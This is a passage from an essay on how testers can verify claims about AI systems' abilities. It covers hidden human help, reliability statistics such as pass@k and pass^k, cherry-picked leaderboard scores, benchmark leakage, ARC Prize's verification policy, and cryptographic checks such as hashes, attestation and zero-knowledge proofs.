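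The basic precaution is to forbid contact with the system after anyone has opened the tasks. If the developer runs the test, the testers have to trust the developer to comply. They can enforce the rule on machines they control if they run the test themselves, as First Proof's organisers did in the second round. The rule doesn't cover a strategy that somebody wrote into the harness beforehand.

Testers can go further by running the system on a machine with no network connection, which would cut off a call centre like Nate's. They would still have to inspect the hardware, since a person could be hidden inside it, as in the Turk. Such a test is hard to arrange for leading models, because a company would have to hand over a copy or let the testers into its building. An offline machine can also contain prepared strategies or worked solutions. Unless the testers collect the answers directly, somebody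 can choose between them or edit them afterwards.

Full, time-stamped logs should reveal hints, because a hint normally reaches a model as text. The times may also reveal a live operator, since a model tends to write at a fairly steady pace while a person pauses before the hard parts, although software could disguise the pauses. Logs won't show that a person read ten answers on another screen and chose which one to submit. A developer who keeps the logs can also leave out whole runs.

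Time limits can make live human answers impossible. With 200 questions in ten minutes, one person would have three seconds for each. But 200 hidden workers could take one question each and have the full ten minutes. To prevent this, testers should release each question only after they receive the answer to the one before. Short limits also cause capable but slow systems to fail, and they don't suit research. First Proof's 24-hour limit was much shorter than the four to five weeks the contributors of Problem 5 had needed. For Problem 1, however, a referee thought that an expert who knew the right papers could find a solution in a few hours. Even under a strict limit, a hidden person could still choose quickly between finished answers or use strategies prepared in advance.

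Graders who don't know where an answer came from are less likely to be generous to a famous company, or to fill a gap in a proof because they assume the system understood it. First Proof's organisers gave each system a random animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, and assigned two or three experts to each solution. This makes the marks fairer, but it can't detect any of the five kinds of help, because a proof secretly written by a mathematician would get the same mark.

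### The intervention record

Some interventions are unavoidable, because computers crash and files fail to open. Testers should therefore publish a record of everything a person did after the tasks were open, with the time, the person's role and what they had seen. A made-up record might look like this:

| Time | Intervention | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Restarted the system after a power cut | Unaided, if the rules allowed restarts |
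| 11:40 | Told the system that its third step was wrong | Assisted |
| 13:15 | Fixed a formatting error that stopped an answer from opening | Unaided, if both versions are published |
| 14:05 | Chose the second of three answers | Assisted |

The testers can then report one score for unaided tasks and another that includes assisted ones. Before the test, they need to decide how to count each type of intervention, or they will be tempted to excuse the ones that helped.

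An operator who restarts the system whenever an answer looks bad is effectively choosing between answers. A safer rule allows restarts only after specific error messages and forbids the operator from looking at the answers first.

Strict rules against human help can leave a test with fewer results. In First Proof's second round, one system produced no solution to Problem 6 because of a technical fault, so the referees had 39 solutions to grade instead of 40. The organisers did, however, try to fix minor formatting errors, which is reasonable because such fixes don't change the mathematics.

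For years, California required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to keep a similar record, reporting how often the system disengaged or a safety driver took over. The counts were hard to compare, partly because the companies drove in different conditions and had to judge which takeovers qualified. An intervention record has the same weakness if the developer writes it, since the developer can leave out any kind of help. The record is much more reliable if the testers control the machine and write it themselves.

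## One-off demonstrations and repeatable results

Keeping people out of a test doesn't show that the system could pass it again. A one-off demonstration is a success shown once, under conditions its maker chose, that others cannot repeat. A company's video of its robot making coffee in a stranger's kitchen is a typical example. The video could mislead viewers in three ways:

- The success was luck. The robot usually spills the coffee, but this time it didn't.
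- The company picked the success from many attempts. The robot failed in nineteen kitchens, and the company published only the twentieth.
- Nobody can recreate the conditions. The company used a special version of the robot and has since taken it apart, as IBM did with Deep Blue.

A few more runs would probably show if a success was due to luck. If the company had chosen which run to show, more runs would reveal this only if it had to report every attempt, because otherwise it could choose among the new runs too. If the special robot no longer exists, nobody can find out whether its success was typical.

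### What a run of successes can show

Suppose a system has a 30% chance of succeeding on each try, regardless of how the other tries go. The chance that it succeeds at least once in ten tries is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. A company that can film ten attempts and choose which one to publish will almost always have a success to show.

Requiring a perfect record, by contrast, can fail a reliable system. A system that is right 96% of the time has only a 0.96⁵, or about 82%, chance of being right five times in a row, so it would fail nearly one in five such tests.

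A perfect record also shows less than people tend to think. If a system's true failure rate is *f*, it will succeed *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that testers can't rule out with 95% confidence:

| Successes without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

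A system that succeeds thirty times in a row might still have a failure rate of one in ten, which is far too high for a robot that handles boiling water.

Repeated tries at the same question usually aren't independent. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model's answers can differ from one try to the next. But the question is equally hard each time, and the model has the same gaps in its knowledge. Two models could both score 96% in different ways. The first has a 4% chance of answering any question wrong on each try, while the second always gets the same 4% of questions wrong and the rest right. If testers ask each question five times, the first model will get all five tries right on about 82% of the questions, and the second on 96%.

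Testers therefore need to calculate the chance of repeated success for each task before averaging. Raising the overall average to the fifth power would give 82% for both models, which is wrong for the second. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) calculates it task by task for 507 business tasks, with 20 tries at each.

One attempt can also change the conditions for the next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the usual formulas hold only if earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged. If a system books the last seat on a flight during its first attempt, it faces a harder task on the second. Testers have to reset everything between attempts.

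### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers use two measures with confusingly similar names. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. For independent tries that each succeed with probability *p*, the formulas are

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

With ten tries, the two measures give very different pictures of the same systems:

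| Success rate on one try | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | 0.0006% |
| 80% | almost 100% | 11% |
| 96% | almost 100% | 66% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 90% |

*τ-bench* (Yao et al., 2024), a benchmark of customer-service tasks, introduced pass^k. Pass@k was already common in programming benchmarks, where it makes sense because automated tests can identify a program that works. A customer trying to change a flight can't pick the best of ten conversations, so the system has to succeed every time.

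In practice nobody knows *p*, so testers estimate both measures from *n* tries with *c* successes:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The second formula gives the share of possible groups of *k* tries that contain only successes.

*AgentWorld* (2026) applies these formulas to a system that succeeded in eight out of ten tries. With *k* at 8, pass@k is 100%. Only one of the 45 possible groups of eight tries contains no failure, so pass^k is 1 ÷ 45, or 2.2%. *AgentWorld* interprets this as a 2.2% chance that eight users in a row will all have a good experience, but ten tries are too few for a reliable estimate when *k* is 8. The formula gives the right answer on average over many experiments, but the result of a single experiment can be far off. If the system's true success rate were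 80%, it would satisfy eight independent users in a row about 17% of the time.

Many researchers don't collect enough data for either measure. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes the common practice of reporting only the success rate on one try, often based on a single run of the benchmark.

### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Google researchers published a benchmark in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). It measures how consistently models answer 544 questions that most people find simple. For example, models must count how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, or name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

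The questions come in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants. The variants might change the names, the order of the clauses or the layout of a picture, but not the logic or the difficulty. Kelly and colleagues gave each question to a model six times. They used the results to estimate the chance that the model would get all four questions in a family right on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers.

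The five best of the 18 models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Small differences on a single try became large ones on this stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try, but 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

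Kelly and colleagues distinguish a model's ceiling, which is what it can do at least once in several attempts, from its floor, which is what it does every time. They argue that most benchmarks measure the ceiling by setting ever harder problems, which hides failures on easy ones. The top five models had a ceiling of 100%.

That ceiling is very generous, though, because a model gets full credit for a family if it answers any one of the four questions correctly in 16 tries, even if it could never answer the other three. Kelly and colleagues conclude that when leading models fail, it is rarely because they lack the ability. This doesn't fit GPT-6.2 Astra very well. It was right at least once in four tries on 97.9% of questions, and right all four times on 97.5%. If tries were independent, a model that scores 97.8% on one try would get all four right only 91.5% of the time. Astra's results therefore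 rarely changed between tries, and it seems to have got roughly eleven questions wrong every time.

Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model failed on all six tries, and half from questions it sometimes got right. Different models often failed the same question. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant of a spatial puzzle but rarely missed the other three. About 73% of wrong answers were mistakes in visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging directions. Asking the models to reason for longer helped much less with these mistakes than with text.

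The 86% doesn't show that models are less reliable than people, because nobody asked people to answer every variant four times. Four people tried each original question, and 90.8% of their answers were right, which is below the best models' single-try scores. If errors were independent, someone with that success rate would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the exam isn't a fair sample of everyday requests. A test of AGI that demanded a perfect floor would fail nearly everyone, so testers should measure people under the same rules before setting a pass mark.

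### When the tested model isn't the released one

In December 2024, OpenAI invited ARC Prize to test a new reasoning model called o3 on the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% on 100 semi-private tasks with six samples per task, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples per task. ARC Prize later put the cost of the higher-scoring run at about $4,560 a task. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o had scored 5%.

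OpenAI released o3 to the public four months later and confirmed it was a different model from the preview. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the released version scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. OpenAI said customers couldn't get as much computing power as the preview had used. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks but hadn't directly trained the released model on them. The released model could handle images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat.

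An outside organisation ran the December test on a hundred unpublished tasks and disclosed the special training and the cost, so the result was neither a fluke nor a hidden selection. But nobody could repeat it with the product that shared the tested model's name. Several things had changed at once, so the product's lower scores also can't show how much of the original result came from the extra computing, the special training or the model itself.

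ARC Prize avoided another kind of selection when it left a high-effort run of the released model off its leaderboard. The model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right, but the answers that came back first tended to be for easier tasks. If the missing answers counted as failures, the score would be about 30%.

The second case involves Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In April 2025, Meta released the model Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its high score there. The programmer Simon Willison's *Llama 4* quotes the announcement, which attributes the score to "an experimental chat version". That version ranked second, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). When Arena tested the standard version that anyone could download,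 it ranked 32nd.

Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which its answers were long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this model was customised to please voters. Meta denied training its models on test sets. The fall of thirty places exaggerates the gap, because neighbouring models on the leaderboard often had nearly identical scores. Even so, people who chose Llama 4 because of its ranking got a different model from the one that had been ranked.

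Yann LeCun, then leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This is especially damaging to a claim of generality, because if one version is good at conversation and another at mathematics, a table that combines their best scores describes a system that doesn't exist. The scores come from separate models, without even a dispatcher to send each task to the right one.

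### Publishing the best of many versions

A company can mislead people even if it releases exactly the model it tested. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 model versions on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. Companies could see how each version did and publish only the best score.

Every measured score contains some luck, and the highest of several scores is likely to contain more good luck than most. In symbols, if a company measures *N* equally good models and their scores are s₁ to s_N, then

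E[max(s₁, …, s_N)] > E[s₁]

where E is the average over many repetitions of the experiment. To check this in practice, Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked for the AI company Cohere, submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059.

Arena's *Our response* correctly objects that the error ranges for the identical copies overlap, so the difference is only the expected noise. But a company that can choose its best score benefits from this noise. If each score has a standard error of about ten points, roughly that of the two copies, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average. Arena itself estimates the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and adds that it disappears as new people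 vote on the released model.

Fresh votes remove the luck, because a version that was lucky in earlier votes is no more likely than any other to be lucky again. They don't remove the effects of choosing a version that suits the test. If voters like emoticons, the version that uses the most may keep winning however many votes are collected. Arena argues that helping companies find their best model is good, and for a chatbot it may be. But when a company uses a test of general ability to choose its entry, the score no longer shows how the model does on something it wasn't selected for.

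The problem is worse for a test with a pass mark, because one lucky pass can produce a headline. If each of 27 versions has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 75% chance that at least one will pass.

Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to a stated number of private versions, such as three at a time. As of April 2026, the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* is milder. It still allows companies to test many versions privately, but marks a model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted since its release. A company that puts a model on the leaderboard early must also confirm in writing that it will release the same one. If it doesn't, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. These rules deal well with the Llama 4 problem and with lucky scores, but readers still can't see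 how many versions the company tried.

### Three ways to repeat a result

The simplest way to repeat a result is to run the same system on the same tasks again. This shows how much luck was involved, but a system can succeed every time without being general. ARC Prize's replay script for its public games gets full marks on every run because its stored moves never change. A hidden expert can also succeed repeatedly, as the chess players inside the Turk did for decades. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines outcome consistency as consistently succeeding or consistently failing at the same task. A system that always fails is therefore consistent too, so testers need to report consistency alongside the success rate.

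Testers can instead run the same system on fresh tasks. *System 2 thinking in OpenAI's o1-preview model* (2024) describes an early experiment that both repeated a test and used a fresh one. The researchers gave the model the same mathematics exam twice, and some answers that were right the first time were wrong the second. They also worried that the model had seen the answer key in training, which repeating the exam couldn't reveal. So they gave it another exam, published in May 2024, seven months after the reported end of the model's training data.

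Fresh tasks also provide more information for the same effort. If the results of *n* tries have a correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth about

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent tries. Ten attempts at one question with a correlation of 0.9 are worth only 1.1 independent attempts. In Humanity's First Exam, the correlation within a family was only 0.09 to 0.20 for the twelve best models, so four variants were worth about 2.5 to 3.1 unrelated questions. A tester who can afford a hundred attempts will usually learn more from a hundred different tasks than from ten tasks repeated ten times. This is also why one run over ARC-AGI-3's 55 private games, which is what ARC Prize usually reports, can be good evidence, while one run of a single game is not.

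Independent replication means that another team obtains the result with its own staff and equipment, and preferably with tasks it wrote itself. It is the only one of these methods that can catch a maker who leaves out failures or secretly helps the system. It also shows whether the published description is complete. If the second team can't get the system to work, the first team may have relied on something it didn't mention. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* lists what a record should include, such as the versions used, the budget, the prompts, the tools, the memory and when people could step in. Even with a perfect record, nobody can repeat the test once a company withdraws the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5.

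Supporting a claim of generality mainly requires fresh tasks from many task families that the developer couldn't predict. Independent replication is also necessary before outsiders can rely on the result. Repeating the same tasks matters least, although a few repeats can show, with little effort, whether a failure was a one-time slip or a real gap in ability.

### When one success is enough

Sometimes a single success is conclusive. In November 2026, mathematicians and AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Kelly and colleagues cite a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The theorem is proved whether the first attempt succeeded or the ten-thousandth. Nobody could have stored the answer in advance, because it wasn't yet known.

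A success like this is also strong evidence of ability. Guessing gets a four-option question right a quarter of the time, so one right answer shows little. The chance of producing a long, correct proof by guessing is practically zero. If a system found the proof, it was able to do so at least once, however often it fails elsewhere.

But readers can't tell from the proof how often the system would succeed, or how much of the proof came from a person. If a company sets its model a thousand open problems and the model solves one, the solution is just as valuable to mathematicians, but the success rate is 0.1%.

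The proof also can't show that the system is general. One example is enough to establish that a system can do something, but generality is a claim about a whole range of tasks. Leading models that excel at mathematics still sometimes miscount coffee mugs, and a program that did only mathematics might have found the same proof.

A discovery is hard to repeat with later models because they may have learned the published proof in training. Testers could rerun a saved copy of the original system without internet access to see how often it finds a proof. They would learn more about its range by giving it unsolved problems from other fields, but few of those have answers that can be checked as conclusively as a proof.

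## Checking a claim from outside

A computer can check a proof line by line, but nobody can check a claim of general ability that way. Most people hear of a pass from the company's own announcement and can't repeat the test themselves. They can still learn a lot by asking four questions:

- **Who wrote the test?** A company that writes its own test can choose tasks that suit its system.
- **Who has seen it?** Anyone who has seen the tasks could have trained a system on them or passed them on.
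- **Who ran it?** The people running a test control how many attempts there are and which ones they report.
- **Who paid?** Testers who depend on a company's money may hesitate to publish a bad result.

### The ARC Prize Verified policy

ARC Prize's testing policy, ARC Prize Verified, is one of the fullest published answers. ARC Prize writes the tests and runs them itself. It shows its private contest tasks only to a few trusted people. It sends the semi-private tasks to companies' servers. The companies agree not to keep these tasks, but ARC Prize accepts that some may leak over time, so it plans to release a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

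ARC Prize takes donations from AI companies, including free use of their models, and publishes a list of donors. Under its policy, donors get no access to hidden tasks and can't delay a result. Board members and staff who own shares in a company, or have worked for it, must stay out of decisions about testing its models. If a company lets ARC Prize test a model before release, ARC Prize must publish the result within 30 days of the release. Three academics, Todd Gureckis, Melanie Mitchell and Vishal Misra, review the policy and the general approach, but not each result.

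The policy is stricter for outside developers who want a verified score. They must publish their full code, which ARC Prize reads to check that it doesn't record the tasks or contact unknown services. ARC Prize then replaces the public tasks with hidden ones and runs the code itself. It can't inspect a commercial model this way, because the company keeps it secret. The commercial scores that make headlines therefore depend more on contracts and trust than small teams' scores do.

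Outside developers' public and semi-private scores must also be close together:

| Benchmark | Set on which ARC Prize expects higher scores | Largest gap allowed |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Public | 10 percentage points |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Neither | 3 percentage points |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Semi-private | 15 percentage points |

Comparing a system's scores on public and semi-private tasks is a sensible way to catch memorisation of the public ones, but ARC Prize's limits on the gap are crude because they ignore its direction. A system that scored 60% on ARC-AGI-3's public games and 46% on the semi-private ones would be within the limit. Yet ARC Prize considers the semi-private games easier, so the lower score on them suggests overfitting.

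The limit for ARC-AGI-2 may be too tight. Each of the two sets has 120 tasks. If the tasks were random draws from one pool, a system that could solve half of them would show a gap of more than 3 points between its scores on the two sets about two times in three, by chance alone. ARC Prize matched the sets for difficulty, which should reduce the problem, but some honestly built systems could still fail.

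For commercial models, ARC Prize tracks the gap between scores on the public tasks and scores on the semi-private ones. If the semi-private scores catch up, those tasks may have leaked. But the gap also closes as both scores approach 100%, so this warning sign is least useful for the best models.

### Gaps in the policy

ARC Prize bases each published score on a single run, so readers can't see how much a score would vary on a second try. Leakage is also a growing risk. By late November 2026, ARC Prize listed ARC-AGI-3 scores for models from eight companies, all tested on the same 55 games. If one company kept the data, either by breaking its promise or by accident, it could spoil the games for every later comparison.

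Some results are missing. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 have ARC-AGI-3 scores, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, released in the same three months, don't. ARC Prize promises to explain when it leaves out a reasoning level, but the list doesn't include a reason for these gaps. They may only reflect a small organisation's limited time and money. ARC Prize also counts its publication deadline from a model's release, so the score of a model that is never released may stay secret.

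All twelve of GPT-6 Astra's runs went over ARC Prize's spending limit of $10,000 a run, and together they cost about $359,000 at retail prices. Neither the policy nor ARC Prize's report on Astra mentions an exception.

This could affect comparisons between models. If ARC Prize had stopped Astra at $10,000, any unfinished levels would have scored zero. Any company whose model it did stop at $10,000 would have good reason to complain. Readers also can't tell who paid for the Astra runs, because ARC Prize reports retail prices even when a company supplies the computing for free. ARC Prize could settle both issues by publishing the exception, the reasons for it and who paid for the runs.

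### The sealed contest

Entrants in ARC Prize's yearly contest submit their whole system, which attempts tasks that nobody outside the organisation has seen. It runs on hardware the organisers specify, without internet access, so the tasks never reach a company's servers and no developer can step in during the run.

The 2026 results came out on 4 December. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25%, up from a winning score of 24.03% a year earlier. Four teams passed the 85% target in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*. All the winning systems are open source, so anyone can examine and rerun them.

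Frieder explains how one highly ranked entry fitted a large language model into the contest's limits. The model has 176 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At the usual 16 bits each, they would take up about 352 gigabytes, but the four graphics cards available for ARC-AGI-2 hold only 96 gigabytes in total. Frieder removed some of the less useful parts of the model and stored most of the rest at three bits per number. At three bits, even the full model with nothing removed would need only about 66 gigabytes. Further training helped the compressed model imitate the original.

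Several copies of the compressed model then worked on each puzzle independently, with twelve hours for the whole test. The entry scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard, which is weaker evidence than a final score because contestants can check it while they improve their systems.

Chen's score is also indirect evidence that commercial models can score highly without leaked tasks. With modest hardware, Chen's system reached 91.25% on tasks that never left ARC Prize's control. ARC Prize lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, which is only slightly higher, and a leading model could make up that difference without a leak.

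The seal can't show whether a system is general. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. That is well above the 2025 winning score, but nobody would expect such a small model to do much besides these puzzles. The contest also excludes the strongest commercial models, because their makers won't hand them over.

### How repeated submissions leak a private test

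Every score reveals a little about the hidden tasks. Suppose a contestant's program solves 40 of 120 tasks. The contestant submits it again with one change, so that it leaves a task blank if the grid contains any blue. If the score drops to 30, ten of the tasks it can solve contain blue. More changes of this kind would gradually reveal more of what the test contains.

Copying the test this way would take a long time. A score out of 120 has 121 possible values, so it carries at most log₂ 121, or about 6.9, bits of information. One large ARC grid, with 900 cells in ten colours, takes about 3,000 bits to specify. A thousand submissions could therefore reveal at most two such grids.

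Selection is a greater danger, and it doesn't require anyone to cheat. As with the model versions on Chatbot Arena, the best of many scores is usually due partly to luck. Suppose a team submits a hundred versions that can each solve a different half of all such puzzles. On a test of 120 tasks, the best version will score about 61%, but on a fresh test it will probably fall back to 50%.

In the 2024 contest, 1,430 teams submitted 17,789 entries, according to ARC Prize (2024). ARC Prize acknowledged weaknesses in the private set, which had only 100 tasks and hadn't changed since 2019. The two contests of 2026 drew 98,208 entries in total.

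Organisers can limit the number of entries, or round the scores so that small changes don't show. It is better to rank the finalists on a second set of tasks and keep those scores secret until the contest ends. ARC Prize does this, so luck on the public leaderboard can't have produced Chen's 91.25%. It is also retiring ARC-AGI-2 from its contests after this year.

### Continual-ARC

Another way to protect a test is to publish the method and keep only the final tasks secret. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) does this with a test of whether a system improves with experience. The system works through a long series of coloured-grid puzzles in which the same rules recur with new grids. It gets at most eight attempts at each puzzle and is told only whether each one was right. It can also request up to eight worked examples. It loses one point for each wrong attempt or example, and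 all 16 if it fails the puzzle.

Afterwards, the testers freeze the system and give it new grids for the 25 rules it has met, followed by 100 puzzles with rules it hasn't. Comparing the results shows whether the system stored solutions or improved generally. One system had saved a separate program for each rule. Compared with a version that started afresh on every puzzle, it used 65% fewer points on familiar rules but only 3% fewer on new ones, which could be chance. Another system had adjusted its model's parameters as it went, by imitating a stronger model. It used 57% fewer points on familiar rules and 29% fewer on new ones.

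All these puzzles are public, so developers could prepare for them. Lenton and colleagues verify other people's systems by running the code on 50 rules that only they have seen, 25 for the series and 25 for the test on new rules. This is a good check against memorised answers, but 25 rules per test is a small sample of what a system might meet. The limit of eight attempts prevents guessing only within a single puzzle, so if developers could submit improved versions indefinitely, they would slowly fit their systems to the secret rules.

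### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A private test is not a safeguard if the company being tested has a copy. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that experts wrote for the test and that had never appeared online. Leading models solved less than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25%.

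On the same day, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. In January, it emerged that OpenAI also had most of the problems and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known that OpenAI was involved. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and explained that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. OpenAI had only verbally agreed not to train on the problems.

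There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke this promise. Even without training on the problems, OpenAI could have used them to decide which kinds of mathematics to practise, for example, or which version of a model to announce. OpenAI also ran the test itself. FrontierMath did well on the question of who wrote the test, because experts wrote original problems for it, but it did badly on the other three. For the first two months, outsiders didn't have the facts to answer those three questions.

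Epoch AI then explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems, and began to set aside about 50 whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't receive. When Epoch AI added a harder group of 50 problems in 2025, it held back 20 of them. In its own tests in April 2025, the released version of o3 scored about 10%. OpenAI had used more computing in December, the released model was different and Epoch AI had changed the set of problems, so the drop from December's score isn't evidence of cheating.

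If OpenAI's models did much better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had received than on the held-back ones, something would be wrong. But 50 held-back problems can reveal only a large difference. For a model that scores about 25%, a gap of less than about 13 percentage points between those 50 and the other 250 could easily be chance.

### Fingerprints published in advance

Some checks don't require anyone's word. A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the whole code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code. Testers can use one to prove that they didn't change the answers after seeing the results:

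1. They put the answers in a file and add a long random number.
2. They calculate the file's fingerprint and publish it before the test.
3. After the test, they publish the file.
4. Anyone can calculate the fingerprint again and compare the two.

The random number matters because many answers are short. If the file contained only "42", a developer could calculate the fingerprints of all the likely answers and see which one matched. First Proof's organisers encrypted their answers for a similar purpose.

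A matching fingerprint doesn't show that the answers are right or that nobody leaked them. Dishonest testers could also publish fingerprints for ten different answer files and later reveal only the most convenient file, so testers should publish a single fingerprint where everyone will see it.

A company can fingerprint its model as well. If it does this before the testers open the tasks, it can't train the model on them and then claim the model is unchanged. But outsiders don't have the model, so they can't calculate its fingerprint themselves. They need another way to check that the fingerprinted model produced the score.

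### Sealed chips

Some modern processors can run a program in a sealed part of memory that even the machine's owner can't read. The processor calculates the program's fingerprint and signs it with a secret key that its manufacturer built in. Engineers call this attestation. It could let a company and a group of testers run a test without showing each other their secrets:

1. Both sides agree on a test program and publish its code.
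2. The processor loads the program and signs its fingerprint.
3. The company and the testers each check the signature. The company then sends its encrypted model, and the testers send their encrypted tasks.
4. The program runs the test inside the sealed memory.
5. The processor signs the score, together with the fingerprints of the model and the tasks.

Christoph Schnabl and colleagues at Cambridge described such a system in *Attestable Audits* (2025) and built a prototype that tested one of Meta's Llama models. The approach would let ARC Prize test commercial models on its fully private tasks without the companies seeing the tasks. It would also rule out a hidden operator if the program accepted only the model and the tasks.

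Everyone still has to trust the chip and its manufacturer. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. For less than $1,000, they built a device that sits between the processor and its memory, and used it to extract secret keys from machines with Intel and AMD processors. With such a key, an attacker can sign a false statement about what a machine is running. The attack requires physical access, which an AI company has if it owns the servers. A sealed test is therefore more convincing in a data centre that neither side controls.

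### Proving a score without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing its secret inputs. In a test, the secret input is the model. The company publishes the model's fingerprint and receives the tasks. With each answer, it supplies a proof that the model with that fingerprint produces that answer to the task. Anyone can check the proof with a short program. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), Tobin South and colleagues proposed combining such proofs into a single proof of a whole benchmark score.

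The mathematics relies on polynomials, expressions such as x³ + 2x. The company's software turns every step of the calculation into polynomials that match exactly only if all the steps are correct. Instead of repeating the calculation, the checker compares them at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points, so if the checker picks from *p* possible points, the chance of missing an error is at most

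*d* ÷ *p*

If *d* is a trillion and *p* is about 10⁷⁶, a typical size, that chance is about one in 10⁶⁴. Extra random numbers hide the model's parameters.

The proofs are easy to check but take a lot of computation to produce. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun and colleagues took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. In *zkGPT* (2025), Wenjie Qu and colleagues needed less than 25 seconds for GPT-2, a far smaller model from 2019 that normally runs in a fraction of a second. Leading models are much larger, and a single test can involve millions of words of reasoning.

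Testers could reduce the work by asking for only some of the proofs. The company would first submit all its answers, and the testers would then choose 30 at random. If the company had faked 10% of the answers, the chance of missing all the fakes would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.

A proof of this kind would show that no person wrote or edited the answers, since every word would have to come from the model. It wouldn't show what the model had learned in training, so a model that had memorised the whole test could still produce a valid proof of a perfect score. The company would also see the tasks, as it does in ARC Prize's semi-private tests, whereas a sealed chip can hide them from the company.

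### Secret tests and published tests

Publishing a test lets outsiders check it for mistakes, but it also lets developers train on it. Models had learned the answers to SWE-bench Verified because it was public. But OpenAI's audit of the benchmark also found at least 82 faulty tasks out of 500. If the benchmark had been secret, only its owners could have done that audit, and everyone else would have had to trust their result.

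The best solution so far is to keep a test secret until the systems have taken it and then publish everything. First Proof (2026) describes a good example, the third round of its mathematics test. Five AI systems tried ten unpublished research problems between 2 and 5 October, with 24 hours each and no human input. Thirty experts met on 8 and 9 October to grade the solutions without knowing which system had written them. On 14 October the organisers published the problems, the human and AI solutions, the referees' reports, the source code, the costs and the logs, so anyone who doubts a grade can check it.

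However, the organisers can use each problem only once. They plan another round for January 2027, which will need new research problems and experts to grade the answers. Rounds are also hard to compare. OpenAI's entry solved seven problems in October, two more than in the round before, but the October problems may have been easier for it.

A large benchmark can publish a random sample instead. If a secret test of 500 tasks had as many faults as SWE-bench Verified, a random sample of 25 would contain at least one faulty task about 99% of the time. But somebody independent has to choose the sample, and reviewers have to look closely enough to notice the fault. ARC-AGI-3's public games can't serve as such a sample, because ARC Prize deliberately made them different from the hidden ones.

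The owners can also show the whole test to a few outside experts who promise to keep it secret. This would be a natural extra job for ARC Prize's academic panel. Such a review costs little and could catch unfair or broken tasks, but other people would have to trust the experts, and anyone who sees the tasks could leak them.

For a claim as important as AGI, delayed publication is worth the expense. The other methods suit routine tests, whose owners need to reuse the same tasks many times.

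### METR's review of Anthropic

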